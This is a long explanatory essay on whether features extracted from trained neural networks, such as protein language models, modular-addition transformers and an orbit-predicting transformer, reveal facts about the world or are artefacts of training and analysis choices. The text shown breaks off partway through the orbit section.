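# Are Concepts Extracted from Neural Networks Facts About the World or Artefacts of the Model?

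## How does a trained network become evidence for a scientific claim?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Researchers in physics, neuroscience, genomics, protein science and medicine use trained networks to make predictions, often without needing to know how the networks work inside. But some researchers reason that if a network predicts well, training has probably captured some regularity of the subject, perhaps one that nobody has yet written down. They look inside the network for parts that respond to something recognisable, and take what they find as a clue about proteins, orbits or disease. The study of a network's internal computations is called mechanistic interpretability. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams,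 Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that what they extract from protein models can help generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms.

A network's internal structure has more than one source. Part of it may reflect the subject. The rest may be an artefact, meaning structure that comes from the random numbers that started the training, the design of the network, the tool a researcher used to look inside, or the way researchers collected the data.

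Protein language models are a good case because biologists have already recorded a great deal about proteins in databases. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each position in the chain is a residue. To train the model, engineers hide some residues and adjust the weights until the network can fill them in from the others. The training data contain only sequences, with no notes on what any residue does. ESM-2, a widely studied family of such models, ranges in size from 8 million weights to billions. Six links connect a protein in a living organism to a statement about proteins based on the internal workings of ESM-2.

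| Link | In the protein case | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| World to measurements | Laboratories sequence some organisms and store the proteins in databases | The sample is lopsided, or the way of collecting it leaves a pattern of its own |
| Measurements to trained network | Training adjusts the weights until the network fills in hidden residues well | Many different networks would do equally well, and this one may rest on a pattern that fails elsewhere |
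| Network to activations | A researcher runs a protein through the network and records the numbers at one layer | Another layer would give another picture |
| Activations to feature | An algorithm splits those numbers into candidate features | The algorithm imposes structure |
| Feature to label | A person, a database or a language model names what the feature responds to | The name is too broad, or several names fit equally well |
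| Label to claim about proteins | The researcher concludes something about biology | The pattern helps prediction but plays no part in how proteins work |

A mistake at one link carries through to the last, and careful work at later links does not repair it. With proteins, problems can arise at the first link. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, put the number of microbial proteins on Earth at 10^12 to 10^14, and the number with a curated enzyme class below 300,000. Related proteins also share residues partly because those residues serve a function and partly because the proteins have a common ancestor, and a network can use either kind of similarity to predict a missing residue. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, cite evidence that protein language models mostly store patterns of coevolution (residues that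 change together over evolutionary time) and do not learn the physics of folding. A feature can therefore reflect a real pattern in the data but track family membership rather than the function a biologist hopes to find.

The second link involves chance. A number called the seed fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing the seed produces a network with somewhat different internals.

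The third link produces the raw material, which is the network's activations. As a protein passes through the network, each layer turns each residue into a list of numbers, and the pattern of these numbers is the network's learned representation of the protein. Each list has 320 numbers in the smallest ESM-2 and 2,560 in the version with 3 billion weights. None of the numbers is labelled "binding site" or "helix".

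### Getting a feature out

The simplest approach is to examine single units, or neurons, for example by checking which residues make the 57th of the 320 numbers large. This usually isn't very informative, because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. A property may instead correspond to a direction, which is a weighted mixture of many neurons. A feature is a unit or direction in the learned representation that responds to some property of the input. It becomes a concept when a researcher gives it a meaning in the scientific domain.

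Researchers use the word "feature" in different senses, which can mislead readers. In the looser sense, a feature may be present in the network's activations without the output depending on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, reserve the word for structures that also affect the network's behaviour, and they allow for concepts that have no human name.

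If the researcher already knows which property to look for, the simplest tool is a linear probe:

ŷ = g(W h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one residue, W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer, b is a list of constant offsets, and ŷ is the probe's prediction. The function g turns raw scores into probabilities when the answer is a category and leaves them unchanged when it is a number. To train a probe for whether a residue lies in a helix, the researcher takes residues whose structure is known and adjusts W and b until ŷ agrees with the known answers, without changing the network's own weights. The researcher then tests the probe on other residues. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to follow a network layer by layer, and found that the categories became steadily easier to separate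 with a linear cut in deeper layers.

A probe with high accuracy shows that information about helices is present in the activations in a simple form. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form that no linear formula can pick up. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews existing criticisms of the method, including poor baselines, the arbitrary choice of classifier, and the fact that it yields only correlations. Probes are also limited as a tool for discovery, because they need labelled examples and so can find only properties that somebody has already named.

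The sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, small network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, popularised the version with a TopK rule, which in its basic form is:

f = TopK(W_e h + b)

ĥ = W_d f

Again h is the list of activations. The encoder W_e is a table of weights that gives every feature in the dictionary a raw score, and b is an offset. TopK keeps the K largest scores and sets all the others to zero, which leaves f, the list of feature activations. The decoder W_d has one column per feature, and each column is a direction in the learned representation. Multiplying W_d by f adds up the columns of the active features, each in proportion to its score, and gives ĥ, an approximation of h. Training adjusts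 W_e, W_d and b to make the squared difference between h and ĥ as small as possible. (Gao and colleagues also subtract a learned constant from h at the start and add it back at the end.)

For example, if the dictionary has four features with raw scores 0.2, 3.1, −0.4 and 1.7, and K is 2, then f is (0, 3.1, 0, 1.7). The reconstruction is 3.1 times the second column plus 1.7 times the fourth. Real dictionaries are far larger. Simon and Zou expanded the 320 activations of the smallest ESM-2 into 10,240 features. They used an older method that, instead of fixing K, adds a penalty on the total size of f to the training objective.

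The method assumes that each activation is approximately a sum of a few directions out of many. A good reconstruction does not establish that the directions mean anything, so researchers still have to check what the features respond to. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with K = 1 could reproduce every activation perfectly by holding a separate feature for every possible input, but it would contain no interesting structure.

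### Matching features to what biologists know

The check is unusually concrete for proteins because expert curators record what is known about individual proteins in the Swiss-Prot database. The records often go down to the residue, noting for example that a particular stretch is a kinase domain or that a particular residue binds zinc. Simon and Zou used the database to build a matching procedure that later work has adopted.

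They took 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins and split them into two halves. They rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and turned it into an on/off signal at five different cut-offs. For each pair of a feature and an annotation they then computed two quantities. Precision is the share of residues with the feature on that really carry the annotation. Recall would normally be the share of annotated residues at which the feature is on, but that penalises a feature for being specific. One of their features activates at just two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its precision is perfect and its ordinary recall is 0.011, because the annotated domain is hundreds of residues long. So Simon and Zou count recall by domain: a domain counts as found if the feature activates correctly anywhere in it. On that count the same feature has a recall of 1.0.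 The two quantities combine into one score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and a score above 0.5 counts as a match.

That threshold is more lenient than it sounds. A feature that touches every annotated domain at least once has a recall of 1, so it passes with a precision just over one third, which means that nearly two thirds of the residues where it activates may lie outside the annotation. With 10,240 features, 433 annotations and five cut-offs, there are also about 22 million comparisons in every layer, and some will score well by chance. To guard against this, a pair counts only if it also passes 0.5 on the second half of the proteins. These proteins are held out only in the sense that they played no part in choosing the pairs. ESM-2 may well have been trained on them or on close relatives. A stricter test uses held-out conditions, meaning sources, instruments,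 species or periods that played no part in training the network or finding the concept.

Under these rules, Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 matching features in a layer, covering up to 143 annotations. Single neurons gave at most 46 matches and covered at most 15 annotations. A copy of the network with shuffled weights, used as a random baseline, gave no matches. The difference between features and single neurons supports the view that ESM-2 spreads biological properties over many neurons at once.

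Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same matching to 476 Swiss-Prot concepts and compared two sizes of ESM-2. They tried a TopK autoencoder and a "Matryoshka" variant, which forces each nested group of features to reconstruct the activations on its own.

| Network | Autoencoder | Concepts matched, of 476 | Domains, of 256 | Motifs, of 37 |
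|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 3 billion weights | TopK | 233 (48.9%) | 195 | 5 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion weights | Matryoshka | 233 (48.9%) | 193 | 6 |
| ESM-2, 8 million weights | TopK | 95 (20.0%) | 72 | 3 |
| ESM-2, 8 million weights | Matryoshka | 72 (15.1%) | 50 | 2 |

The larger network clearly does better. With the TopK autoencoder it gains 138 concepts, but 123 of them are domains, the long stretches that whole protein families share. Results for short motifs hardly change. A feature that mainly recognised families would do well on domains, so the total gain does not by itself show that the larger network represents the roles of individual residues in finer detail.

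The count also depends on the autoencoder, not just the network. The small ESM-2 yields 95 concepts with one autoencoder and 72 with the other, while Simon and Zou used a third on the same network and found 143 from a slightly shorter list of concepts. Parsan and colleagues also allowed 100 active features per residue in both networks, a limit that is more restrictive when reconstructing the larger network's 2,560 numbers than the smaller one's 320. They also caution that autoencoders trained on identical data can learn different features.

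### Two kinds of claim

One feature in Simon and Zou's collection activates on a single conserved residue in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. That is a claim about the model, and anyone with the weights can settle it by running proteins through ESM-2 and the autoencoder. The feature also activated strongly on one protein for which Swiss-Prot lists no Nudix motif. Whether this protein has the motif anyway is a question about the protein itself, which further work on ESM-2 could not settle. Simon and Zou found the evidence in InterPro, a separate database of protein families and sites, which lists a Nudix motif for the protein.

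A concept can also be real when no extracted feature matches it. For 243 of the 476 concepts, at most one of the two autoencoders on the large ESM-2 had a feature that reached the threshold, and for all but a few, neither did. Curators have evidence independent of ESM-2 that those binding sites and motifs exist, so the gap reflects the network, the autoencoder or the scoring rule.

People forget this more easily when the news is good. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give the reason for restraint. A network may reach its predictions through representations or computations quite unlike the process that generated its training data, so a researcher cannot assume that the one corresponds to the other. Training rewards correct guesses about hidden residues, and any route to a correct guess earns the same reward. For that reason they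 treat a mechanism found in a model as, first of all, "a source of hypotheses about that domain". It earns a higher status only through evidence from outside the interpretability analysis and, where possible, from outside the model: new datasets, experiments, measurements native to the field. Even to get a hypothesis precise enough to test, they argue, researchers should respect six principles, which they number from zero:

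- P0: what researchers see inside a network depends on how they measure it.
- P1: the unit of explanation (neuron, feature, circuit, whole population) is itself a hypothesis.
- P2: information that is present in a network may play no part in its computation.
- P3: showing that a component affects the output does not show what job it does.
- P4: knowing the jobs of the parts does not yet tell how the parts depend on one another.
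- P5: researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions and training runs, and reconsider the unit of explanation in that light.

All six concern the quality of claims about the model. A researcher could satisfy all of them and still learn nothing about proteins, though the resulting prediction would be specific enough for a laboratory to refute.

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) make a related distinction. They call a model interpretable if people can understand its structure, and explainable if people can map that structure onto domain knowledge. In their view, a scientific discovery needs both. This requirement fits the Nudix case well because the relevant knowledge already existed. It is harder to apply to a new concept, because the domain has no existing knowledge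 that matches it.

Sometimes researchers can test features against a measurement instead of a label. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) uses deep mutational scanning, a laboratory technique that measures how well a protein still works after each of many mutations. The researchers trained autoencoders on unmutated proteins, without any of the laboratory results, and picked out features that matched known functional annotations. They then counted the positions at which a mutation pushed such a feature below its normal level. The higher the count, the more function the protein had lost in the assay. This is much better evidence than another database match, because the assay results were not used to make the features. However, ESM-2 is already good at predicting the effects of mutations, so a harmful mutation might disturb labelled and unlabelled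 features alike. Researchers would need to compare the two to show how much the biological label contributes.

### Confirming a known concept and proposing a new one

A feature that matches the Swiss-Prot entry for zinc fingers is a useful test of the method, but it adds nothing to biology because biologists already knew the concept. The Nudix case goes further because it involves a protein where the database had missed a known concept, but it still doesn't reveal a new one. Any new concept would have to be among the features that Swiss-Prot annotations don't account for, which make up more than 80% of Simon and Zou's features. Those features probably also include artefacts, mixtures of concepts, and subcategories too narrow for anyone to have named. The F1 score can't distinguish between these possibilities because it compares a feature with an existing label, so when there is no label,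 it can't show whether an unexpected activation is an error or a discovery.

The philosopher Tim Räz (2023) observes in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that matching features against a fixed list can only return the best item on the list, and the right answer may not be on it. Philosophers of science call this the problem of the "bad lot". Letting people name the feature freely removes the list, but the same examples fit many descriptions. Räz gives the example of a unit in an image network that responds to pictures of aeroplanes. A person labels it "plane", but the property that drives it may be a shiny tube with horizontal bars. If every shiny tube in the data is a plane, we cannot tell from the examples which property drives the unit.

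Language models now write many of these descriptions. Simon and Zou gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets of proteins on which a feature was strongly, weakly or not at all active, and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used the description to predict the feature's activation on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72 over 1,200 features. This result supports the descriptions as summaries of when a feature activates in the model, but gives weaker support to their biological claims. Claude also received database information about each protein, so a description could predict activation well by naming a protein family and still be wrong about what within the family matters.

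Feature labels can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored well on an automated test even though the feature did not activate on most uses of the word. A precise label can also mislead. Hu, Cheng and colleagues worked with a newer protein model, ESMC-6B, whose autoencoder has 16,384 features, all described by GPT-5. The description of their most informative feature for hydrolases, enzymes that break bonds with water, gives the textbook catalytic machinery of that class. Yet the mutual information they report for it, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, is 0.025. Given the make-up of their dataset, that is less than a twentieth of the uncertainty about whether a protein is a hydrolase, so the feature on its own barely predicts the enzyme class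 that its label seems to explain.

A method's success with known concepts is only limited evidence that the new ones it finds are right. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for features that go with a high melting temperature in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some features picked out residues that protein engineers already associate with stability, including disulfide bonds, the chemical bridges that hold parts of a protein together. Others picked out residues that nobody had characterised. Because the method found disulfide bonds unprompted, there is some reason to take its other features seriously. But the experts recognised the disulfide feature because they already knew about disulfide bonds, and the unrecognised features are by definition the ones that matched nothing known. A method can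 be right about most of the first group and wrong about most of the second.

So the track record is a reason to run an experiment, but it cannot replace one. Simon and Zou treat their own proposals this way. One of their features activates next to the residues that bind a sugar compound in a bacterial enzyme, and also on related proteins for which Swiss-Prot lists no binding site. They suggest which residues in these proteins form the missing sites, and add that the suggestion needs further validation. A biochemist could test it by mutating those residues and seeing whether the sugar still binds.

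## Why do equally accurate networks differ inside?

Because training rewards only correct answers, many settings of a network's weights usually do equally well. Researchers call this underspecification. Networks with the same test score can give different answers on new kinds of input, and even networks that give the same answer to every input can have quite different activations.

### Same score, different behaviour

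D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how widespread the problem was in the machine learning of the time. One of their examples needs no neural network at all. In a standard model of an epidemic, infections at first grow at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days for which they stay infectious. Early case counts reveal the growth rate but not β or D separately. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does β = 0.45 with D = 4. The early curves look the same, but at the peak about 30% of the population is ill in the first case and about 12% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model from different starting guesses for D, they got a wide variety of forecasts, including two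 that matched the early data identically and put the peak orders of magnitude apart. Anyone who took the fitted D as an estimate of how long patients stay infectious would largely have been reading back the starting guess.

The seed serves as a neural network's starting guess. To measure its influence, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same design on the same data several times with different seeds. They confirmed that the copies scored alike on ordinary test data, then gave them all a stress test, a set of inputs that differs from the training data in a way that matters in practice. One of the networks they studied detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. It learned first from everyday photographs and then from retinal images from the United States and India. The researchers made ten copies that differed only in the random starting point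 of this second stage. The stress test used 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

The score was the chance that a copy ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one. It varied more between copies on the new camera than on the 3,712 ordinary test images. Scores vary more on small samples, but a statistical test suggested that sample size did not explain the gap (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). The researchers also checked how well the probabilities given by two of the copies matched the actual rate of disease. The results for the two copies were nearly identical on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the fifth. If the training data had simply rewarded a misleading pattern, all the copies should have gone wrong in the same way. However, the evidence comes from only one unseen camera and ten networks, and D'Amour and colleagues did not look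 inside the networks but inferred from their outputs that they process images differently.

A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up small contributions from many genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that their effects are hard to separate in the data, so analysts group them into clusters and keep one representative of each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of representatives, from a mostly British sample in the UK Biobank. The scores did about equally well on other British participants, but their performance varied far more on "non-British" participants, and a score's rank in one group only weakly predicted its rank in the other (correlation 0.135). Each score contains a definite list of variants, but for most of them, another variant from the same cluster would have predicted eye pressure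 in the British sample about as well.

Changing the seed is a weak way to search for alternatives, because the copies still share a design and a training method. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, looked for alternatives on purpose. They trained several models at once and penalised them for relying on the same things. The penalty uses each model's input gradient, a list of numbers that gives how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For two models f₁ and f₂ and an input x, it is

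cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x))

which is 1 when the two gradients are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles. On its own, this leaves a loophole. Two models could differ only in how they respond to changes that never occur in real photographs, such as a change to one isolated pixel, and behave identically on everything else. A second penalty closes the loophole by keeping the gradients close to the directions in which natural images vary.

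With this method, Teney and colleagues obtained three models that answered questions about photographs and gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data, while relying on different parts of the picture. They conclude that, without further assumptions, ordinary test accuracy is not enough to identify which model will hold up under new conditions. The result also limits what can be concluded from agreement between seeds. Every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well, so ten copies may agree on a concept because they share a bias, even though the data would allow a different concept.

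### Same function, different units

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still differ inside. For example, both networks below take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and return their sum. Each has two hidden units and a readout that multiplies each unit's value by a weight and adds the results.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | x₁ and x₂ | 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + x₂ |
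| Readout weights | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Activations for x = (3, 1) | 3 and 1 | 7 and 4 |
| Output | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 × 7 + 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Output with the first unit set to zero | 1 | 4 |

Each unit in the first network stands for one input, whereas in the second, one unit already holds the answer and the readout doesn't use the other. A researcher who studied only the second network might write a paper about 2x₁ + x₂, the quantity held by the unused unit, although it has no role in the output. It would look important because, if x₁ and x₂ vary independently and by the same amount, the unused unit carries five sevenths of the total variance in the activations. A linear probe for x₁ would succeed on both networks, even though no single unit in the second represents x₁, because subtracting one of that network's activations from the other gives x₁ (here, 7 − 4 = 3).

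Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when its behaviour does not determine its internal parameters. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study the general case for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps:

ŷ = W₂ W₁ x = (W₂ Q⁻¹)(Q W₁) x

Here W₁ turns the input x into hidden activations and W₂ turns those into the output ŷ. Q can be any reversible mixing of the hidden units, because the next layer undoes it. In the example, Q has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). This leaves so much freedom that Braun and colleagues could choose weights for which the hidden activations, plotted as points, trace an elephant while the network still solves its task perfectly.

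They did something similar with a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They reshaped its activations on 1,024 images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image, though the exact outputs may have changed. Reordering the units preserves the outputs exactly, as does duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, or adding units whose outgoing weights are zero, like the idle unit in the table.

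Braun and colleagues proved that robustness to noise in the weights forces the linear networks' activations to reflect the task, while good performance on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. If the idle unit's readout weight drifts from 0 to 0.1, the second network's answer for (3, 1) moves from 4 to 4.7, while the same drift in one of the first network's readout weights adds at most 0.3. The arrangements least affected by such noise keep both the activations and the readout weights small. In those arrangements, the training data determine how similar the activations for any two inputs are. The individual units are still arbitrary, because rotating the whole arrangement preserves all the similarities.

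A network fresh from training is unlikely to contain an elephant like the one Braun and colleagues produced. They had to run a separate optimisation to create it, and the digit network they started from, trained from small initial weights, had activations that grouped the images by digit. A network can be accurate with almost any internal arrangement, but training makes some arrangements more likely than others, which creates a separate problem.

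### Unequal shares of the activations

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on tasks where they knew exactly which properties of the input mattered. In the basic experiment, a small network receives 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and is trained to compute two properties of them, each with its own output. The easy property is the value of one input, and the hard property is whether the sum of four others is odd. The remaining inputs are noise. After training, the network computes both properties perfectly on new data. Neither property matters more than the other, because each determines one output.

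The researchers then measured how much of the total variance in the last hidden layer's activations each property explains. They did this by predicting the activations from the property with a linear regression, which is a linear probe in reverse. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up addressed to neuroscientists, puts the easy property's share at over 50% and the hard property's at around 5%. The hard property still affected the network's answers. When the researchers pushed the activations along its direction, the network's answers about it flipped, while its answers about the easy property stayed the same.

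Part of the imbalance comes from learning order, since networks learn easy properties first. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another part arises because a network can compute a complicated property in several ways. For example, it may track intermediate combinations of the four inputs, which a regression on the final odd-or-even answer misses. The researchers therefore also counted variance explained by any pattern of those four inputs. When they used this wider count and trained networks on the hard property first, the gap disappeared.

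A property's prevalence also affects how much of the variance it takes up. In another experiment, the networks learned two easy and two hard properties. One of each kind was present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The networks got all four right, but the rarer property tended to take up less of the variance than the common one of equal difficulty. Rarity may be one reason why Parsan and colleagues' autoencoders matched so many long protein domains and so few short motifs, but their counts cannot separate it from other explanations.

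This is a problem because common analysis methods treat variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and researchers often plot only the first two. In the basic experiment, that plot shows two clusters separated by the easy property and no sign of the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues also ran the network with only its top components. With two, its outputs for the easy property were still perfectly accurate, but its outputs for the hard property were no better than chance until they kept at least four. As they added more easy properties to the task, the hard one moved to even lower-ranked components. They expect, but did not test, that sparse autoencoders have a similar bias, because minimising squared error favours reproducing whatever varies most.

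Comparisons between networks have the same problem. Representational similarity analysis, widely used in neuroscience, measures how similarly one system represents each pair of inputs, does the same for another system, and correlates the two sets of similarities. Lampinen and colleagues report that, by this measure, a network trained on both properties is very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property. In some cases, two networks trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to each other than to a network trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. A high similarity score between a model and a brain could therefore mean that both represent a few simple properties strongly.

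No fixed correction would remove this bias, because it can change direction. In image networks whose connections skip over layers, shape took up more variance than colour, although the networks learned colour faster. The follow-up also rejects ignoring variance altogether, because most directions in the activations are noise. Interventions help to confirm that a candidate feature matters, but researchers usually pick candidates with PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test a weakly represented property. These results do not make the easy property an artefact, since the network uses it. Researchers are more likely to err by missing other properties. A scientist who lists the strongest features in a protein or brain model will tend to find the simple, common ones, and cannot conclude that the model lacks the others.

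### Clocks and pizzas

All these examples compare activations. Trained networks may also differ in their algorithms, the steps by which they get from input to output. Researchers have studied this most closely on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a 59-hour clock, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums. They trained small transformers, networks in which a mechanism called attention controls how information from different inputs is combined. They compared one with ordinary, learned attention to one whose attention was held constant.

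Both networks placed the numbers around circles. Number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers go round in order, and with k = 17 each number sits 17 places on from the one before. Earlier work by Neel Nanda and colleagues had described what happens next in networks with ordinary attention, and Zhong and colleagues call it the clock algorithm. The network multiplies coordinates of the two points to obtain the point at angle w(a + b), and then gives each possible answer c the score

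cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The constant-attention network seemed to do something else, which Zhong and colleagues named the pizza algorithm. It averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The direction of the midpoint from the centre depends on a + b, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies a quarter of the way out from the centre, in the direction of half past twelve, 15° from the top. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The network approximates the doubling with absolute values, which are simple for it to compute, and the score becomes

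|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness because when two numbers lie opposite each other, their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction, so 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 cannot be told apart. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues measured the difference in several ways:

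| Measurement | Constant attention ("pizza") | Ordinary attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the output's sensitivity to a and to b | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Share of variation in the correct answer's score that remains when a − b is fixed | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula also accounted for about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. When they gradually adjusted the strength of attention, networks switched from one pattern to the other, and every run in the comparison reached 100% validation accuracy. However, the two algorithms do not cover every network, since only about a third of the one-layer transformers they trained formed clean circles. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular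 addition without black-boxes*, add that Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling step by listing a layer's outputs for every input, which confirms what the layer does without explaining how.

Two years later, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In the networks, frequencies take the place of the divisors. A neuron with a given frequency is active for a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. A different frequency orders the numbers differently, so its neurons are active for different groups. The correct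 answer is the number that all the groups share. The match with the theorem is approximate because 59 is prime and has no smaller divisors to use.

McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on networks with one to four layers and on many different clock sizes. When they replaced neurons with fitted sine waves, the networks stayed perfectly accurate across a wide range of training settings. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the clock size, as their theory predicts. But the shared algorithm they propose is a template that doesn't specify how a network carries out each step, so the clock and pizza procedures could both fit it and still differ. They themselves compare this to two programs that run the same search with different data structures.

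Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not arise in practice. They start from the finding that a typical first-layer neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b. If both waves have the same offset φ, then

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

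For any φ, the neuron combines the same two bracketed quantities, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. A group of such neurons therefore contains only the pizza. The researchers downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in a group of first-layer neurons, and the points formed the same disc. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the offsets in the two kinds of transformer had very similar distributions.

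This is strong evidence against the clock account, because on that account the multiplication should already have happened by that layer. The differences in outputs and sensitivities that Zhong and colleagues measured remain, and may arise from how later layers finish the calculation. The result was different when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues gave a network the two inputs side by side instead of adding or mixing them first. The offsets were no longer tied together, and the activations formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. They count the torus and the disc as one family, because flattening the torus in the right way gives the disc, but someone who wanted to know what a particular network computes at each step could reasonably count them as two.

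In the networks that do form circles, the circle reflects the fact that numbers wrap around in modular addition. The frequencies, however, vary from run to run. A researcher who examined only one network and found the numbers arranged in steps of 17 could not tell that the circle comes from arithmetic while the choice of 17 comes from the training run.

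## Can design choices decide which theory a network seems to contain?

Some features of a network, such as the frequencies it uses for modular addition, depend on chance, but many more depend on the people who build it. They choose how to represent the input, how much of the past to supply, and what the network has to output. In two cases, one about planets and one about the brain, these choices largely determined which scientific theory researchers found in the activations.

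### A network that predicts orbits

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that every planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted positions accurately, but they applied only to orbits and did not explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits also acquires the law of force.

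The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, ignoring the planets' slight pull on one another. They turned each system into a sequence of 1,000 observations. They also divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network predicted the next position much as a language model predicts the next word. After training on 20 billion tokens, a transformer with 109 million weights predicted the orbits of unseen systems with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. Even when the network predicted 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of what it would have been if it had assumed the planet had not moved.

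This accuracy does not reveal whether the network uses Newton's mechanics, because Kepler's ellipses would also predict the orbits. Vafa and colleagues decided against searching the activations for force. Several different descriptions of a solar system may be readable from the same activations, they argue, and a standard probe cannot tell which one the network uses. They looked instead at how the network learns a new task from a few examples. A few examples are compatible with many answers for all the other cases, so the way a network fills the gaps shows its inductive bias. Their method, the inductive bias probe, works as follows:

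1. The researcher picks a theory and writes down its state, the set of quantities from which everything else follows. For Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. The researcher invents 100 small tasks. In each one, the correct answer is a randomly chosen weighted sum of the quantities in the state, and the task comes with 100 solved examples.
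3. The researcher makes 100 copies of the trained network and fine-tunes each copy on one task, which means training it a little further on those examples.
4. All the copies then answer the same set of unseen inputs.
5. For every pair of inputs, the researcher measures how close together the copies' answers lie.
6. The researcher repeats the procedure with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly, and compares the results.

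In the orbit experiment, the measure in step 5 was

I(x, x′) = − average over tasks of (m(x) − m(x′))²

where m(x) is a copy's answer for input x. If three copies answer 2, 5 and 1 for one orbit and 2, 4 and 1 for another, the squared differences are 0, 1 and 0, and I is −0.33. A value near 0 means that the network treats the two orbits alike whatever the task. A network that worked with Newton's state would treat two orbits alike whenever their states were nearly the same, as the oracle does. Plotting its values against the oracle's would then give a diagonal line. The results for the orbit network fell far from that line. It often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with nearly the same state.

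Vafa and colleagues then tried the quantity at the centre of Newton's theory, the gravitational force between two bodies:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

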